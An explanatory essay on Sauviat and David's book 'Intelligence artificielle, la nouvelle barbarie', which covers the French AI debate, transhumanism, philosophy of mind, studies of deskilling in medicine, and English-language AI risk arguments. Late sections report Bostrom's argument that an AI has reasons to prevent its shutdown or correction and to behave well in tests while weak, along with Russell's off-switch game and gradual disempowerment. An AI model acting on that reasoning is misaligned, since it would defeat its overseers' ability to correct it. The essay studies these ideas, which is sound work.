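# Marie David on transhumanism, superintelligence and human control in "Intelligence artificielle, la nouvelle barbarie"

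## Who is Marie David, and what does the book argue?

Marie David is a French engineer who has led teams working on big data and artificial intelligence (AI) in banking and insurance. With Cédric Sauviat, also an engineer, she wrote *Intelligence artificielle, la nouvelle barbarie* ("Artificial intelligence, the new barbarism"), which the French publisher Éditions du Rocher probably released in 2019. The book explains how AI technologies have developed and criticises what they do to people and societies. Its central claim is that AI carries a troubling view of the human being, and that people who live among AI systems risk becoming passive.

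Sources on the book give little detail. The publisher's description of Sauviat and David's *La nouvelle barbarie*, reproduced by a bookseller, consists of two paragraphs of sales text and a biographical note. A summary of a hearing held before the book was published records the pair's thinking more fully. They spoke on 24 November 2016 to two members of the French Parliament, Claude de Ganay and Dominique Gillot, whose *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017) includes the summary in its annexes. Neither text separates David's views from Sauviat's, so the positions belong to both.

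### Two engineers and a campaign

Both authors graduated from the École Polytechnique, the engineering school that trains many of France's senior engineers and officials. Sauviat runs a company, and the publisher says he has campaigned for several years for a debate on the consequences of AI and often speaks about it in the media. He campaigned as president of the Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle (AFCIA, the French association against artificial intelligence), according to the hearing record, which also lists a Marie David, "ingénieur, éditrice" (engineer and publisher), as a board member. The book's biographical note doesn't mention a career in publishing, and Marie David is not a rare name, but the connection to Sauviat, the same profession and the same cause make it very likely that this is the same person.

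David's career has given her direct knowledge of the AI that companies use on their customers, but no special authority on superintelligence, which nobody had built when she was writing. The hearing covered both subjects.

At the hearing, the AFCIA asked for an outright ban on AI research and on supplying AI systems, whether paid or free. It also proposed less sweeping measures. Companies and laboratories would first have to declare their AI research programmes, so that the state could supervise them as it supervises nuclear activities. A worldwide ban on intelligent weapons such as drones could follow, with immunity for conscientious objectors. The AFCIA also suggested banning any AI system more intelligent than a mouse.

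The most radical of the intermediate measures was to abolish intellectual property in AI algorithms, to remove the commercial motive for developing them. But the association recognized that much AI code was already open, and that companies such as Google DeepMind kept only the know-how for tuning the systems to themselves. It therefore wanted everything that private firms produced in AI research to enter the public domain.

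The AFCIA insisted that the campaign be international, because a purely French one would only weaken the French economy. It also insisted on non-violence, because it expected opposition to AI to turn violent sooner or later and hoped to give that anger another outlet.

The publisher's description of the book contains no call for a ban. The authors may have softened their position by then, or the publisher may have thought the demand would not sell copies. The 2016 programme is good evidence of their earlier views, but weaker evidence of what they ask for in the book.

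### The argument, step by step

According to the publisher's description, the argument starts with geolocation, automatic email replies and shopping suggestions matched to a customer's tastes, small conveniences that have already brought AI into daily life. Its role there keeps growing, and the large digital companies, which French writers call the GAFA (Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon), say this is for everyone's good.

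Sauviat and David answer that AI differs from other technologies and is more than a technical advance, because it contains a philosophy. They say it promotes an equivalence between human and machine, which makes it possible to imagine thought without a thinker. If the problem is the idea of the human being that comes with AI, then reducing errors and bias does not help much, and a system that works very well may be more worrying than one that works badly. The publisher does not state this consequence, but it seems to follow.

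The book then argues that AI, by imitating people, challenges and sometimes surpasses them in areas on which life in society depends. The publisher's examples are justice, medicine and the organisation of work. The authors thus concede that machines can be good at these things, and the publisher's description calls the new services "parfois utiles, certes efficaces" (sometimes useful, certainly efficient). Evidence that an AI system makes better diagnoses than a doctor would therefore not refute their argument.

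The argument then moves from rivalry to harm. People may become passive, their relations with one another may be destroyed, and democracy may be undermined at its foundations. The publisher describes this as a risk, not a forecast. This step needs the most support, since a court or a hospital can use software without visibly damaging democracy, and a sales text is too short to explain how such use would lead to that damage.

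The hearing record does give the AFCIA's reasoning about work. The association challenged the standard economic reply to fears about automation, that new jobs have always replaced the ones machines destroyed. It argued that this past experience no longer applies once machines compete with the human brain, which never had a competitor before. It cited the economists Michael Osborne, Daniel Cohen and Nicolas Colin for the view that robots would take over 30% to 40% of jobs within twenty years. It also cited Cohen's prediction that the middle class would lose its standing as companies handed supervisory jobs to algorithms, and said that doctors and lawyers were at risk too.

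The AFCIA expected this to end in a society without work. The owners of digital companies, and others with enough capital, would form a plutocracy. The middle classes would live on a universal minimum income and fill their days with substitute occupations. Education would decay, since nobody would see much point in investing in people who would never work.

It is fair to argue that a pattern from the age of looms and tractors may not hold for machines that reason. But the figures alone do not show that society will be without work. A loss of 30% to 40% of jobs would leave most jobs in place, so the conclusion also depends on new jobs appearing too slowly. The AFCIA believed they would, and cited Colin in support, but the record contains no estimate of how fast new jobs would appear.

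This picture of a few owners above an idle majority also adds detail to the publisher's claim that the new services mainly enrich the GAFA while dangerously destabilising society.

Finally, Sauviat and David reject the fatalism of what they call the dominant discourse, which presents AI as an irrevocable "sens de l'Histoire" (direction of history). The rest of the book depends on this rejection, since there would be little purpose in warning people about something they cannot change.

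The publisher does not explain the "barbarie" of the title. It most likely refers to the damage to human relations and to democracy, but that is a guess from context.

### Some terms

The description covers the AI of its time. At the hearing, the authors also discussed machines and humans that do not yet exist. Readers need a few definitions to follow that discussion or to compare the authors with English-language writers.

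Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. A superintelligence is a machine intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. The two ideas often appear together, but a person can hope for longer lives without wanting a superintelligence, or expect a superintelligence and dread it.

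Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct or correct the systems that shape their future, whether this happens suddenly or gradually. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. For example, if a video site sets its recommendation system to maximise viewing time, the system might learn to promote whatever keeps people watching, including videos they later regret watching. Misalignment is one way to lose control, but people could also lose it to systems that do exactly what they ask, if they stop checking the results or forget how to do the work themselves.

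None of these four terms appears in the publisher's description. The hearing record covers superintelligence, transhumanism and human control at length, and groups the AFCIA's concerns under three headings: whether AI can stay under human control, how it affects the social and economic order, and what it implies for humanity's idea of itself. The association said it was founded because of the last concern. The book's description has a similar emphasis, with much about the human being and society but nothing about a machine escaping its makers' control.

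### The French debate around 2018

The AFCIA had asked for a ban, but de Ganay and Gillot, the parliamentarians who had listened to it, recommended roughly the opposite. In the main volume of their report, filed on 15 March 2017, they complained that catastrophist images of AI were making it harder for the public to accept the research. They cited an open letter of January 2015 in which 700 researchers and entrepreneurs had warned of AI's potential dangers, and wrote that no serious argument supported its warning that AI could turn malicious. Their first proposal was to avoid overly heavy legal constraints on AI research, and another was to encourage European champions in AI and robotics. They accepted that the "singularity", which they defined as the shift from AI that performs particular tasks to AI with general abilities, could be a risk in the long term.

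The government then asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to develop a policy. His mission ran from September 2017 to March 2018. At the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, Villani later said its purpose was to define a national AI strategy, as a prelude to the one the President announced. In his report, Villani (2018) proposed that companies pool their data, that the state use its purchasing power to support European industry, and that France set up a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, build a supercomputer for researchers and triple the number of people it trained in AI. In a long part on ethics, he also proposed auditing AI systems, researching ways to explain their decisions and assessing their discriminatory effects. Under the heading "Comment garder la main ?"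 (how to keep the upper hand), he discussed predictive policing and lethal autonomous weapons. He too cared about human control, but he sought it through rules for particular uses.

Villani came surprisingly close to Sauviat and David on two points. He wrote that people's visions of AI, often built around underlying political ideologies, play a major and neglected part in steering the field, and he counted the "myth" of the Singularity and transhumanism among the stories that AI's developers had adopted. He also objected to fatalism, arguing that California's dominance encouraged technological determinism, the idea that there was only one path and that France and Europe had no choice but to join others already on it.

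Villani disagrees with Sauviat and David about how to respond to the ideology. He attributes it to the people who currently lead the field, so he thinks France and Europe can develop AI with a purpose of their own. If Sauviat and David are right that the philosophy is part of the technology, a French AI will carry it just as an American one does. Villani's own definition of the field gives their argument some support. He described AI as a programme to understand human cognition and reproduce it, by creating cognitive processes comparable to those of a human being, and that comparison is very near to what they object to. A defender of Villani could answer that an engineer can copy a function without holding any view about what a person is, and much of the disagreement over the book depends on whether that answer is good enough.

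Éric Sadin, a French writer on digital technology, criticised AI from a position similar to Sauviat and David's in the year of Villani's report. Sadin (2018), in *L'intelligence artificielle ou L'enjeu du siècle*, subtitled "anatomy of a radical antihumanism", deplored modern society's obsession with AI, a technology he thought could direct human affairs at the expense of each person's freedom to judge and act. He particularly objected to AI as an authority on what is true. In his account, AI systems deliver verdicts that prompt people to act, and companies and institutions use a great many of these prompts to monetise or steer daily life. He defended forms of reason that leave room for uncertainty and the plurality of living beings. He has since published a book on generative AI, *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025).

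The two books are clearly related, since a person who no longer exercises judgement is also passive. Neither Sadin nor Sauviat and David would accept Villani's remedy of building a better AI in France. The most noticeable difference is that David had managed the kind of teams Villani wanted France to have more of, so it is hard to attribute her objections to ignorance of the technology.

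## What does the book object to in the vision of superhuman machines?

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the classic argument for superhuman machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). What he called an ultraintelligent machine is roughly a superintelligence. His argument has two premises and two conclusions:

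1. Premise: an ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Premise: designing machines is one of those activities.
3. Conclusion: an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Conclusion: those machines could design better ones still, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

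If people can build the first ultraintelligent machine, a machine that designs better than they do should be able to improve on it. An intelligence explosion also requires that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale, its successor scores 120, and each later gain is half the previous one. The scores then approach 140 but never pass it. If each generation instead improves by 20%, the tenth successor scores over 600. Which pattern real machines would follow is an empirical matter, although Good thought the explosion was beyond question.

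He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Writers on AI risk still start from his argument. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) used it to trace a path from current AI to machines that could endanger humanity.

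In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that information technology improves exponentially, because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. He predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity, a period of change so fast and deep that it would transform human life irreversibly, for 2045. He expected people to merge with machines rather than be left behind by them, as Good had expected. Tiny devices in the brain would link neurons to computers, the artificial part of each person's thinking would outgrow the biological part, and eventually there would be no distinction between human and machine. Kurzweil regarded the result as still human, because he thinks our species is distinguished by its habit of reaching beyond its limits.

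### The companies and the vision

Kurzweil's merger is almost literally the equivalence that Sauviat and David complain of. But the publisher's description of their book doesn't mention him or any other transhumanist, and its only accusations are against the GAFA and the other digital giants. Sauviat and David did discuss transhumanism and superintelligence at their 2016 hearing, where they suggested banning any AI more intelligent than a mouse. Such a ban would stop Good's sequence well before it began. Readers have to infer the book's objection to superhuman machines from what Sauviat and David say in it about AI in general.

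In *Entre le désir d'améliorer l'homme et la peur de le perdre*, a talk given two months after the hearing, the French transhumanist Roux (2017) said that transhumanist ideas had won over many of Silicon Valley's best-known figures, including the heads of the GAFA. He named Kurzweil, by then a director of engineering at Google, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a shareholder in Facebook. In his view, it was mostly these companies that were putting transhumanism into practice, through deep learning, self-driving cars and research on ageing. If he is right, the firms that Sauviat and David accuse of profiting from AI are also the ones doing the most to put into practice the philosophy the two writers object to.

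Roux did not share the whole vision. He speaks for France's main transhumanist association, which calls itself "technoprogressiste" (roughly, left-wing transhumanist). He complained that French critics, fascinated by the power of the GAFA, were describing the Californian libertarians who had started the movement. Surveys of the roughly 2,000 members of the movement's international organisation had found about 20% libertarians and more than 40% technoprogressives. His association also thought the Singularity was mostly "eschatologie spirituelle", a spiritual doctrine of the end times, and compared the appeal to Moore's law to a mantra. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

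A person can reject Kurzweil's Singularity and remain a transhumanist. Transhumanists also disagree about whether anyone should build superhuman AI. *Transhumanism and AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes views ranging from seeing no reason to worry to wanting an immediate halt in development, which is not far from the AFCIA's position.

### From equivalence to a person without a subject

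The objection probably begins with measurement. Comparing a machine with a person requires something that both can produce, such as a diagnosis, a ruling or a work schedule. Villani compared the thinking as well as its results when he described AI as an attempt to create cognitive processes comparable to a human being's. Sauviat and David presumably have this kind of comparison in mind when they object to human-machine equivalence.

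They say that this equivalence "permet d'imaginer une pensée sans sujet" (lets people imagine thought without a subject). If thinking is only the production of correct results, it doesn't require anyone who thinks or experiences it. They add that such a thought denies subjectivity. The publisher's account of the philosophy stops there, but the next step follows easily. A person without subjectivity is reduced to a performance, which an employer can rank against others and replace with a better one.

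A judge who sends someone to prison has some idea of what losing a year of life is like, may hesitate, and has to answer for her decision. A program might choose the same sentence, or a fairer one, without any of this. Sauviat and David would presumably say that the program's decision lacks the most important thing, which anyone who considers human and machine equivalent would have to deny.

This argument has a logical gap. Even if a machine gets results without experiencing anything, it doesn't follow that people do the same, just as the fact that aeroplanes fly without muscles doesn't mean that birds have none. The idea of thought without a thinker also predates AI. In the eighteenth century, the German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg suggested that it would be safer to say "it thinks" than Descartes's "I think", just as people say "it flashes" of lightning.

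The argument works better as a claim about habits. A hospital that buys diagnoses from a software company will check whether they are correct, but its managers may gradually stop asking whether anyone has understood the patient. This can happen without the managers holding any theory of the mind. David may well have seen similar habits form in banking and insurance, although the publisher doesn't report this.

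The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem offered a different diagnosis. According to the online review La Vie des idées (2025), he regarded talk of thinking machines as a set of metaphors that scientists had used legitimately as research models and advertising had then turned into clichés. He thought that these metaphors had come to serve an ideological purpose, and that they hid the people who make decisions behind the anonymity of the machine.

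In Canguilhem's account, the thought does have subjects, namely the people who build a system, choose its goal and profit from it. This supports Sauviat and David's attack on the GAFA but counts against their wording. A bank that refuses a loan would be glad if the applicant believed that no one had made the decision.

Besnier, Besse and Duquesne also blamed the vocabulary. In *Intelligence artificielle*, written after the success of the chatbot ChatGPT, they argued that the term "artificial intelligence" had biased discussion since the 1950s. They accepted that algorithms surpass some cognitive functions, but not that this makes them equivalent to human intelligence.

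### If a mind is what it does

Functionalists, probably the best-known philosophical defenders of something like human-machine equivalence, would dispute that such equivalence implies there is no subject. They define a mental state by its role. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince, want relief and avoid the same thing next time. On their view, anything with a state in that role is in pain, whether it is made of neurons or silicon.

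This equivalence does not imply thought without a subject. If a machine had the whole inner organisation of a thinking person, a functionalist would say that it was a subject too. Kurzweil similarly took the question of consciousness seriously. He accepted that no objective test could establish whether another being is conscious, but he still expected people to come to treat machines as conscious.

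A recent French example is even clearer. AFT-Technoprog's *L’être humain face aux nouvelles formes de conscience* (2026) announced a café debate that Roux's association held in Strasbourg. It introduced a speaker who was still at secondary school and had published a manifesto for equality between humans and AI, which he later extended to all consciousnesses, including those of probable extraterrestrials. He attributes subjectivity to more beings than most people do, rather than denying it.

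Sauviat and David therefore need a separate reason to think that machines have no inner life. Ned Block gave a famous one in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). He imagined the people of China linked by radio, each doing the work of one neuron, so that together they controlled an artificial body. This system would be functionally organised like a mind, but it is hard to believe that the nation as a whole would feel a pain that none of its citizens felt. If it would not, functional organisation is not enough to make a mind.

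David Chalmers answered this kind of argument in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. Her behaviour never changes, so she keeps saying she sees bright red. If her experience were fading, she would be badly wrong about it even though her reasoning worked perfectly. Chalmers found this implausible and concluded that her experience would survive.

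Both arguments rely on what readers find hard to believe, so they can't settle the matter. Chalmers's conclusion also covers only machines that reproduce the fine-grained organisation of a brain. It doesn't cover a program that gives the same answers as a doctor by a different process, or the geolocation and automatic email replies mentioned at the start of the publisher's description. Most functionalists would agree that those have no conscious subject. Their reply refutes the idea that equivalence always removes the subject, but it doesn't show that the systems Sauviat and David were writing about have one.

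### Enhancement as a form of freedom

Transhumanists answer instead that technology can give people more freedom. Humanity Plus' *Déclaration transhumaniste* (2009) supports wide personal choice over how people shape their lives, including techniques to aid memory and concentration, therapies to extend life, and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Roux hoped for new senses, new means of expression and contact with other kinds of intelligence, animal and artificial. He also thought a much longer healthy life would let people start again several times, whereas the current path of school, training, a job and retirement gives them roughly one chance. He said the basic question was whether human beings have an essence or are always becoming something else.

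Anyone who holds this position must accept that there is a subject, because the freedom to shape one's own life requires someone whose life it is. Roux also assumed a subject when he expressed doubts about mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mental structures to a computer. He thought that the person on the computer could count as a different person. He could not have said so if he believed that a person is only a performance, because the copy might perform identically. If Sauviat and David meant to accuse all transhumanists of denying subjectivity, they were wrong about Roux.

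Their objection is stronger against the hope of improving people's behaviour, which Roux attributed to many transhumanists. He argued that the human brain has not changed in 200,000 years, and that its aggression and limited empathy suit Palaeolithic conditions better than modern ones. Neuroscience might make it possible to adjust these traits, although he called this a hypothesis that still needed testing. Someone would have to decide which dispositions count as better, which comes close to treating a person as a device to tune for better output. And if a treatment also weakened a person's inclination to object, her later approval would be poor evidence that it had made her freer.

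French writers outside the movement have also seen a case for exploring such changes. In *L’avenir du transhumanisme* (2020), published by the Institut Diderot, the institute's director, the philosopher Dominique Lecourt, wrote that ethics cannot only prohibit and is meant to explore new ways of being. That is a fair criticism of the AFCIA's 2016 programme, which consisted largely of bans. The transhumanists acknowledge that enhancement could increase inequality. Hughes drafted the *Technoprogressive Declaration* in Paris with Roux's association and others, and published it in 2014. It starts by calling the world unacceptably unequal and dangerous.

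The appeal to freedom applies to a patient who chooses a memory implant, but it leaves much of the book's complaint unanswered. For example, when an insurer's software places a customer in a high-risk group, she usually hasn't chosen this, and it doesn't enhance her.

### How far machines now surpass people

People who talk about superhuman machines may mean that machines outperform people at particular tasks, have minds, or will exceed people at everything. The book's objection depends much more on some of these claims than on others.

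Sauviat and David partly accept the claim about tasks, since they say that AI sometimes surpasses people in areas such as justice and medicine. Their worry about society does not require machines to be better than people, because an employer may replace a person with a machine that is slightly worse and much cheaper. Nor does it require machines with a wide range of abilities, since software that only wrote court rulings would raise the whole problem. However, they call AI an example of thought without a subject, which it cannot be if AI systems are themselves subjects, so they need the claim about machine minds to be false. The publisher's description contains no argument on this point.

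The word "parfois" (sometimes) is out of date. David's book came out before AI broke into the collective consciousness, which *IA, quo vadis ?* (Andler and Khamassi, 2026) says happened only a few years ago, like a summer storm. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by the evaluator METR (2025), estimated the length of the tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time skilled humans need for them. On its largely software tasks, the figure was about an hour in March 2025, after doubling roughly every seven months for six years, and it has risen well beyond that since. Programming is a large part of designing AI, so this is also progress towards the ability on which Good's argument rests.

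Mathematics has changed as much. As early as July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students, by solving five of the six problems.

Machines do not yet exceed people at everything. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge their work at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Later agents have scored higher, so that figure does not show how long the gap will last. *Transhumanisme*, a critique in CNRS Le Journal, the magazine of France's national research centre, argues that a machine can be better than a human being only at certain tasks. That is still true, but it would be a risky basis for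 defending human dignity.

Neither METR's time horizons nor the Remote Labor Index measures whether an AI system experiences anything, so even a score of 100% wouldn't affect Sauviat and David's objection about subjectivity. Technical progress therefore can't refute the objection, but no test result can confirm it either.

The mathematician William Thurston made a related point in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He argued that the goal of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. He mentioned the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof came from people's wish to understand why the theorem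 was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was. A correct proof that no person has yet understood is perhaps the nearest thing so far to a "pensée sans sujet". A functionalist might answer that an AI system able to find and explain such a proof would understand it.

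## How could humans lose control, and how does this differ from English-language warnings?

People could lose control in the way that Sauviat and David fear without any superhuman machine, or even a very good one. The publisher's description warns of passivity but doesn't explain how it would come about. The most plausible route has four steps, which are a reconstruction and not the authors' own list:

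1. A system advises the person who decides.
2. The person usually accepts the advice, because it is usually right and checking takes time.
3. With less practice, the person gets worse at judging cases alone and feels less responsible for the result.
4. The organisation loses the staff and knowledge it would need to decide without the system, so it can no longer take the decision back.

This is delegation, which means handing an automated system a judgement that a person used to make. It can happen without being announced, and each step can be sensible for the people who take it.

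### An invented example from insurance

The following example is invented, not taken from the book, and is set in insurance, where David managed AI teams. A life insurer's system recommends whether to accept each applicant and at what price. An officer reviews 100 recommendations a month. In her first month she overrules 10, and two years later she overrules 1. The company's rules still require a human to decide, and she signs every letter.

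She could now be overruling 1% of recommendations for two very different reasons. Suppose the system made 10 mistakes in the first month and she caught them all. If engineers have since improved it so that it makes only 1 mistake, and she catches that one too, no applicant gets a wrong decision. But if it still makes 10 mistakes and she now examines only one file in ten, she will catch about 1, and about nine applicants will get a wrong decision.

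Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, listed further explanations for a very low rate. The cases may be easy, or the workflow may leave no opportunity to disagree. A high rate doesn't prove vigilance either, since staff may just be tired of alerts.

To tell the histories apart, the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on the officer's agreement. A colleague could decide a random sample of files without seeing the recommendations. Or the company could plant ten wrong recommendations and count how many she catches. Catching nine would suggest that she still checks, while catching only one would suggest that she has stopped. A rule that a human must decide doesn't require any such test. Sánchez similarly complains that doctors can comply with laws on medical AI by countersigning a recommendation without examining it.

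### What happens to doctors who use AI

Medicine is one of the book's examples, and researchers have measured parts of how humans could lose control there. In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues tested deference by showing 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

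The experiment shows that experts can follow bad advice, but not how often they do so at work, because no patient's health was at stake and a real product would be wrong much less often. In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice misled doctors about as much when the researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to AI. That weakens the case for treating AI as a special danger, although a single AI system could advise every hospital in a country at once, which no human expert can do.

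The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had begun to use AI routinely. The software helps doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of about a fifth.

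The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The Hospitalist reported that the rate dropped at every centre, but by very different amounts. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts.

A Norwegian trial suggests that using AI may not erode doctors' skills. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm went from 28.3% before AI to 27.2% after its removal for the six experienced doctors, and from 31.9% to 36.3% for the seven inexperienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant,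 but some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

Pedersen and colleagues pointed out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, so skill may dip during use and recover afterwards. This is only partly reassuring, since doctors' skills would not recover in a hospital that never removes the AI.

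The strongest evidence for delegation comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or reading with AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and also supported the radiologists' decisions. According to Sánchez, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other group, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

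The researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, because finding more cancers is less useful if others are missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer such cancers with AI to 18% more, which was enough to show that AI was not substantially worse. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI, and did not increase false alarms among healthy women.

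The trial covered one national programme and one AI system, and it did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm). The expert panel behind *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* still considered the benefit genuine, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

MASAI measured how well doctors work with AI and the Polish study measured how well they work without it, so the two are compatible. A defender of delegation could reasonably say that better results for patients justify the loss of skill, as they did when calculators replaced mental arithmetic. But someone must still be able to tell when the system fails. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When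 researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw one patient at a time had no good way to notice how often it failed.

None of these studies tests whether an organisation can take a decision back, but the workload figure from MASAI suggests how doing so might become difficult. If a hospital responded to a 44% cut in reading workload by employing fewer radiologists, it would struggle to return to double reading.

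### The argument from goals

The best-known English-language warnings begin with the machine. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom defended two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal.

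Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that very different final goals give a system reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI built to make paperclips will make fewer of them if someone switches it off, changes its goal or takes away its resources, so it has a reason to prevent all three even if it doesn't fear or hate people. While it is weak, it also has a reason to behave well, because its makers would correct it if it didn't, so passing their tests is poor evidence that it will behave well later.

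Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). He observed that a robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if it has been switched off. He blamed the standard engineering practice of giving a machine a fixed objective and making it as good as possible at achieving it. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so a powerful machine may sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane count this problem, called misalignment, among the serious flaws of current AI models.

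The argument applies only to systems that plan ahead and can influence whether people stop them. It also concerns the range of possible goals, but engineers don't pick goals from that range at random, and training might favour systems that accept correction. Bostrom and Russell could answer that a system merely pretending to accept correction would look the same in training.

Russell's remedy is a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are. He and his colleagues analysed a simple version in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of costing her 10:

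- If it acts without asking, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it does nothing, the result is 0.
- If it asks, and she blocks the action whenever it would harm her, the average result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The machine does best by letting her stop it. If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by asking.

This assumes that the user checks. If she is like the insurance officer who examines one file in ten, she will block only a tenth of the harmful actions, and the average result of asking falls to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.4, barely better than not asking. Russell's remedy depends on an attentive human, and the book expects delegation to make people less attentive.

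### Where the warnings differ

The publisher's description names neither Bostrom nor Russell, and no direct reference to them in the book has been found. The comparison is therefore an outside reader's, and Sauviat and David are not known to have made it themselves.

The warnings differ first in what people could lose. Bostrom's main fear is extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Sauviat and David fear the loss of democracy, people's activity and their relations with one another, which could all disappear even if everyone stayed alive and well fed. A benevolent machine that ran the world flawlessly would prevent what Bostrom fears most while fully causing the loss Sauviat and David fear. Russell is closer to them than Bostrom is. Near the end of *Human Compatible*, he worries that people will stop learning how their civilisation works once machines can run it, and he mentions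 E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, a 1909 story about people who depend on a machine that breaks down.

Bostrom's and Russell's arguments also depend on a machine that pursues an objective, whereas the book's argument doesn't. The insurer's software can rank applicants without any plan, and the officer can still lose the habit of judging. The common objection that machines don't want anything therefore applies to Bostrom's argument but not to the book's. For the same reason, proof that a system was perfectly aligned would not reassure Sauviat and David.

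In Russell's account, the designers are mainly responsible because they choose the objective and the method. Sauviat and David blame the digital giants, which they say collect most of the profit. Delegation makes it harder to say who is responsible. The officer can point to the recommendation, the software company can point to her signature, and the insurer can point to both. Doctors already face a version of this problem. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. Sánchez also cites a September 2026 article by Daniel Sokol, who reported that England's public health service was facing its first negligence cases in which AI may have played a part.

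The remedies follow from these diagnoses. Bostrom wanted researchers to solve the control problem before anyone built a superintelligence, and Russell wanted a different kind of machine. Neither remedy would help the insurance officer much. The ban that Sauviat's association demanded in 2016 would protect her judgement, but would also deprive Swedish women of better screening.

Sánchez suggests the milder options of regularly auditing how well doctors perform without AI and training them to form their own diagnosis before they look at the system's. Nobody has tested whether these measures work, and general instruction about AI may not be enough. In one trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received some wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including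 those used to price life insurance. But in July 2026 legislators postponed these obligations to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for most medical devices.

### Gradual disempowerment

Some English-language writers have moved much closer to the book's position. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose their influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a sudden takeover.

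In their account, institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. People can therefore put pressure on them by striking, leaving or refusing to fight. That pressure weakens as AI takes over people's roles. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil states can ignore theirs. The companies can spend their growing wealth on changing the laws, which speeds up the process. Competition makes the process hard to stop, since a firm that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that replaces them with AI.

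This gives a reason for the book's claim about democracy. In the workless society that Sauviat's association predicted, most people would have no labour to withhold. But the book emphasises passivity, while Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with bargaining power, which people could lose even if they remained skilled and alert, because no one would need them.

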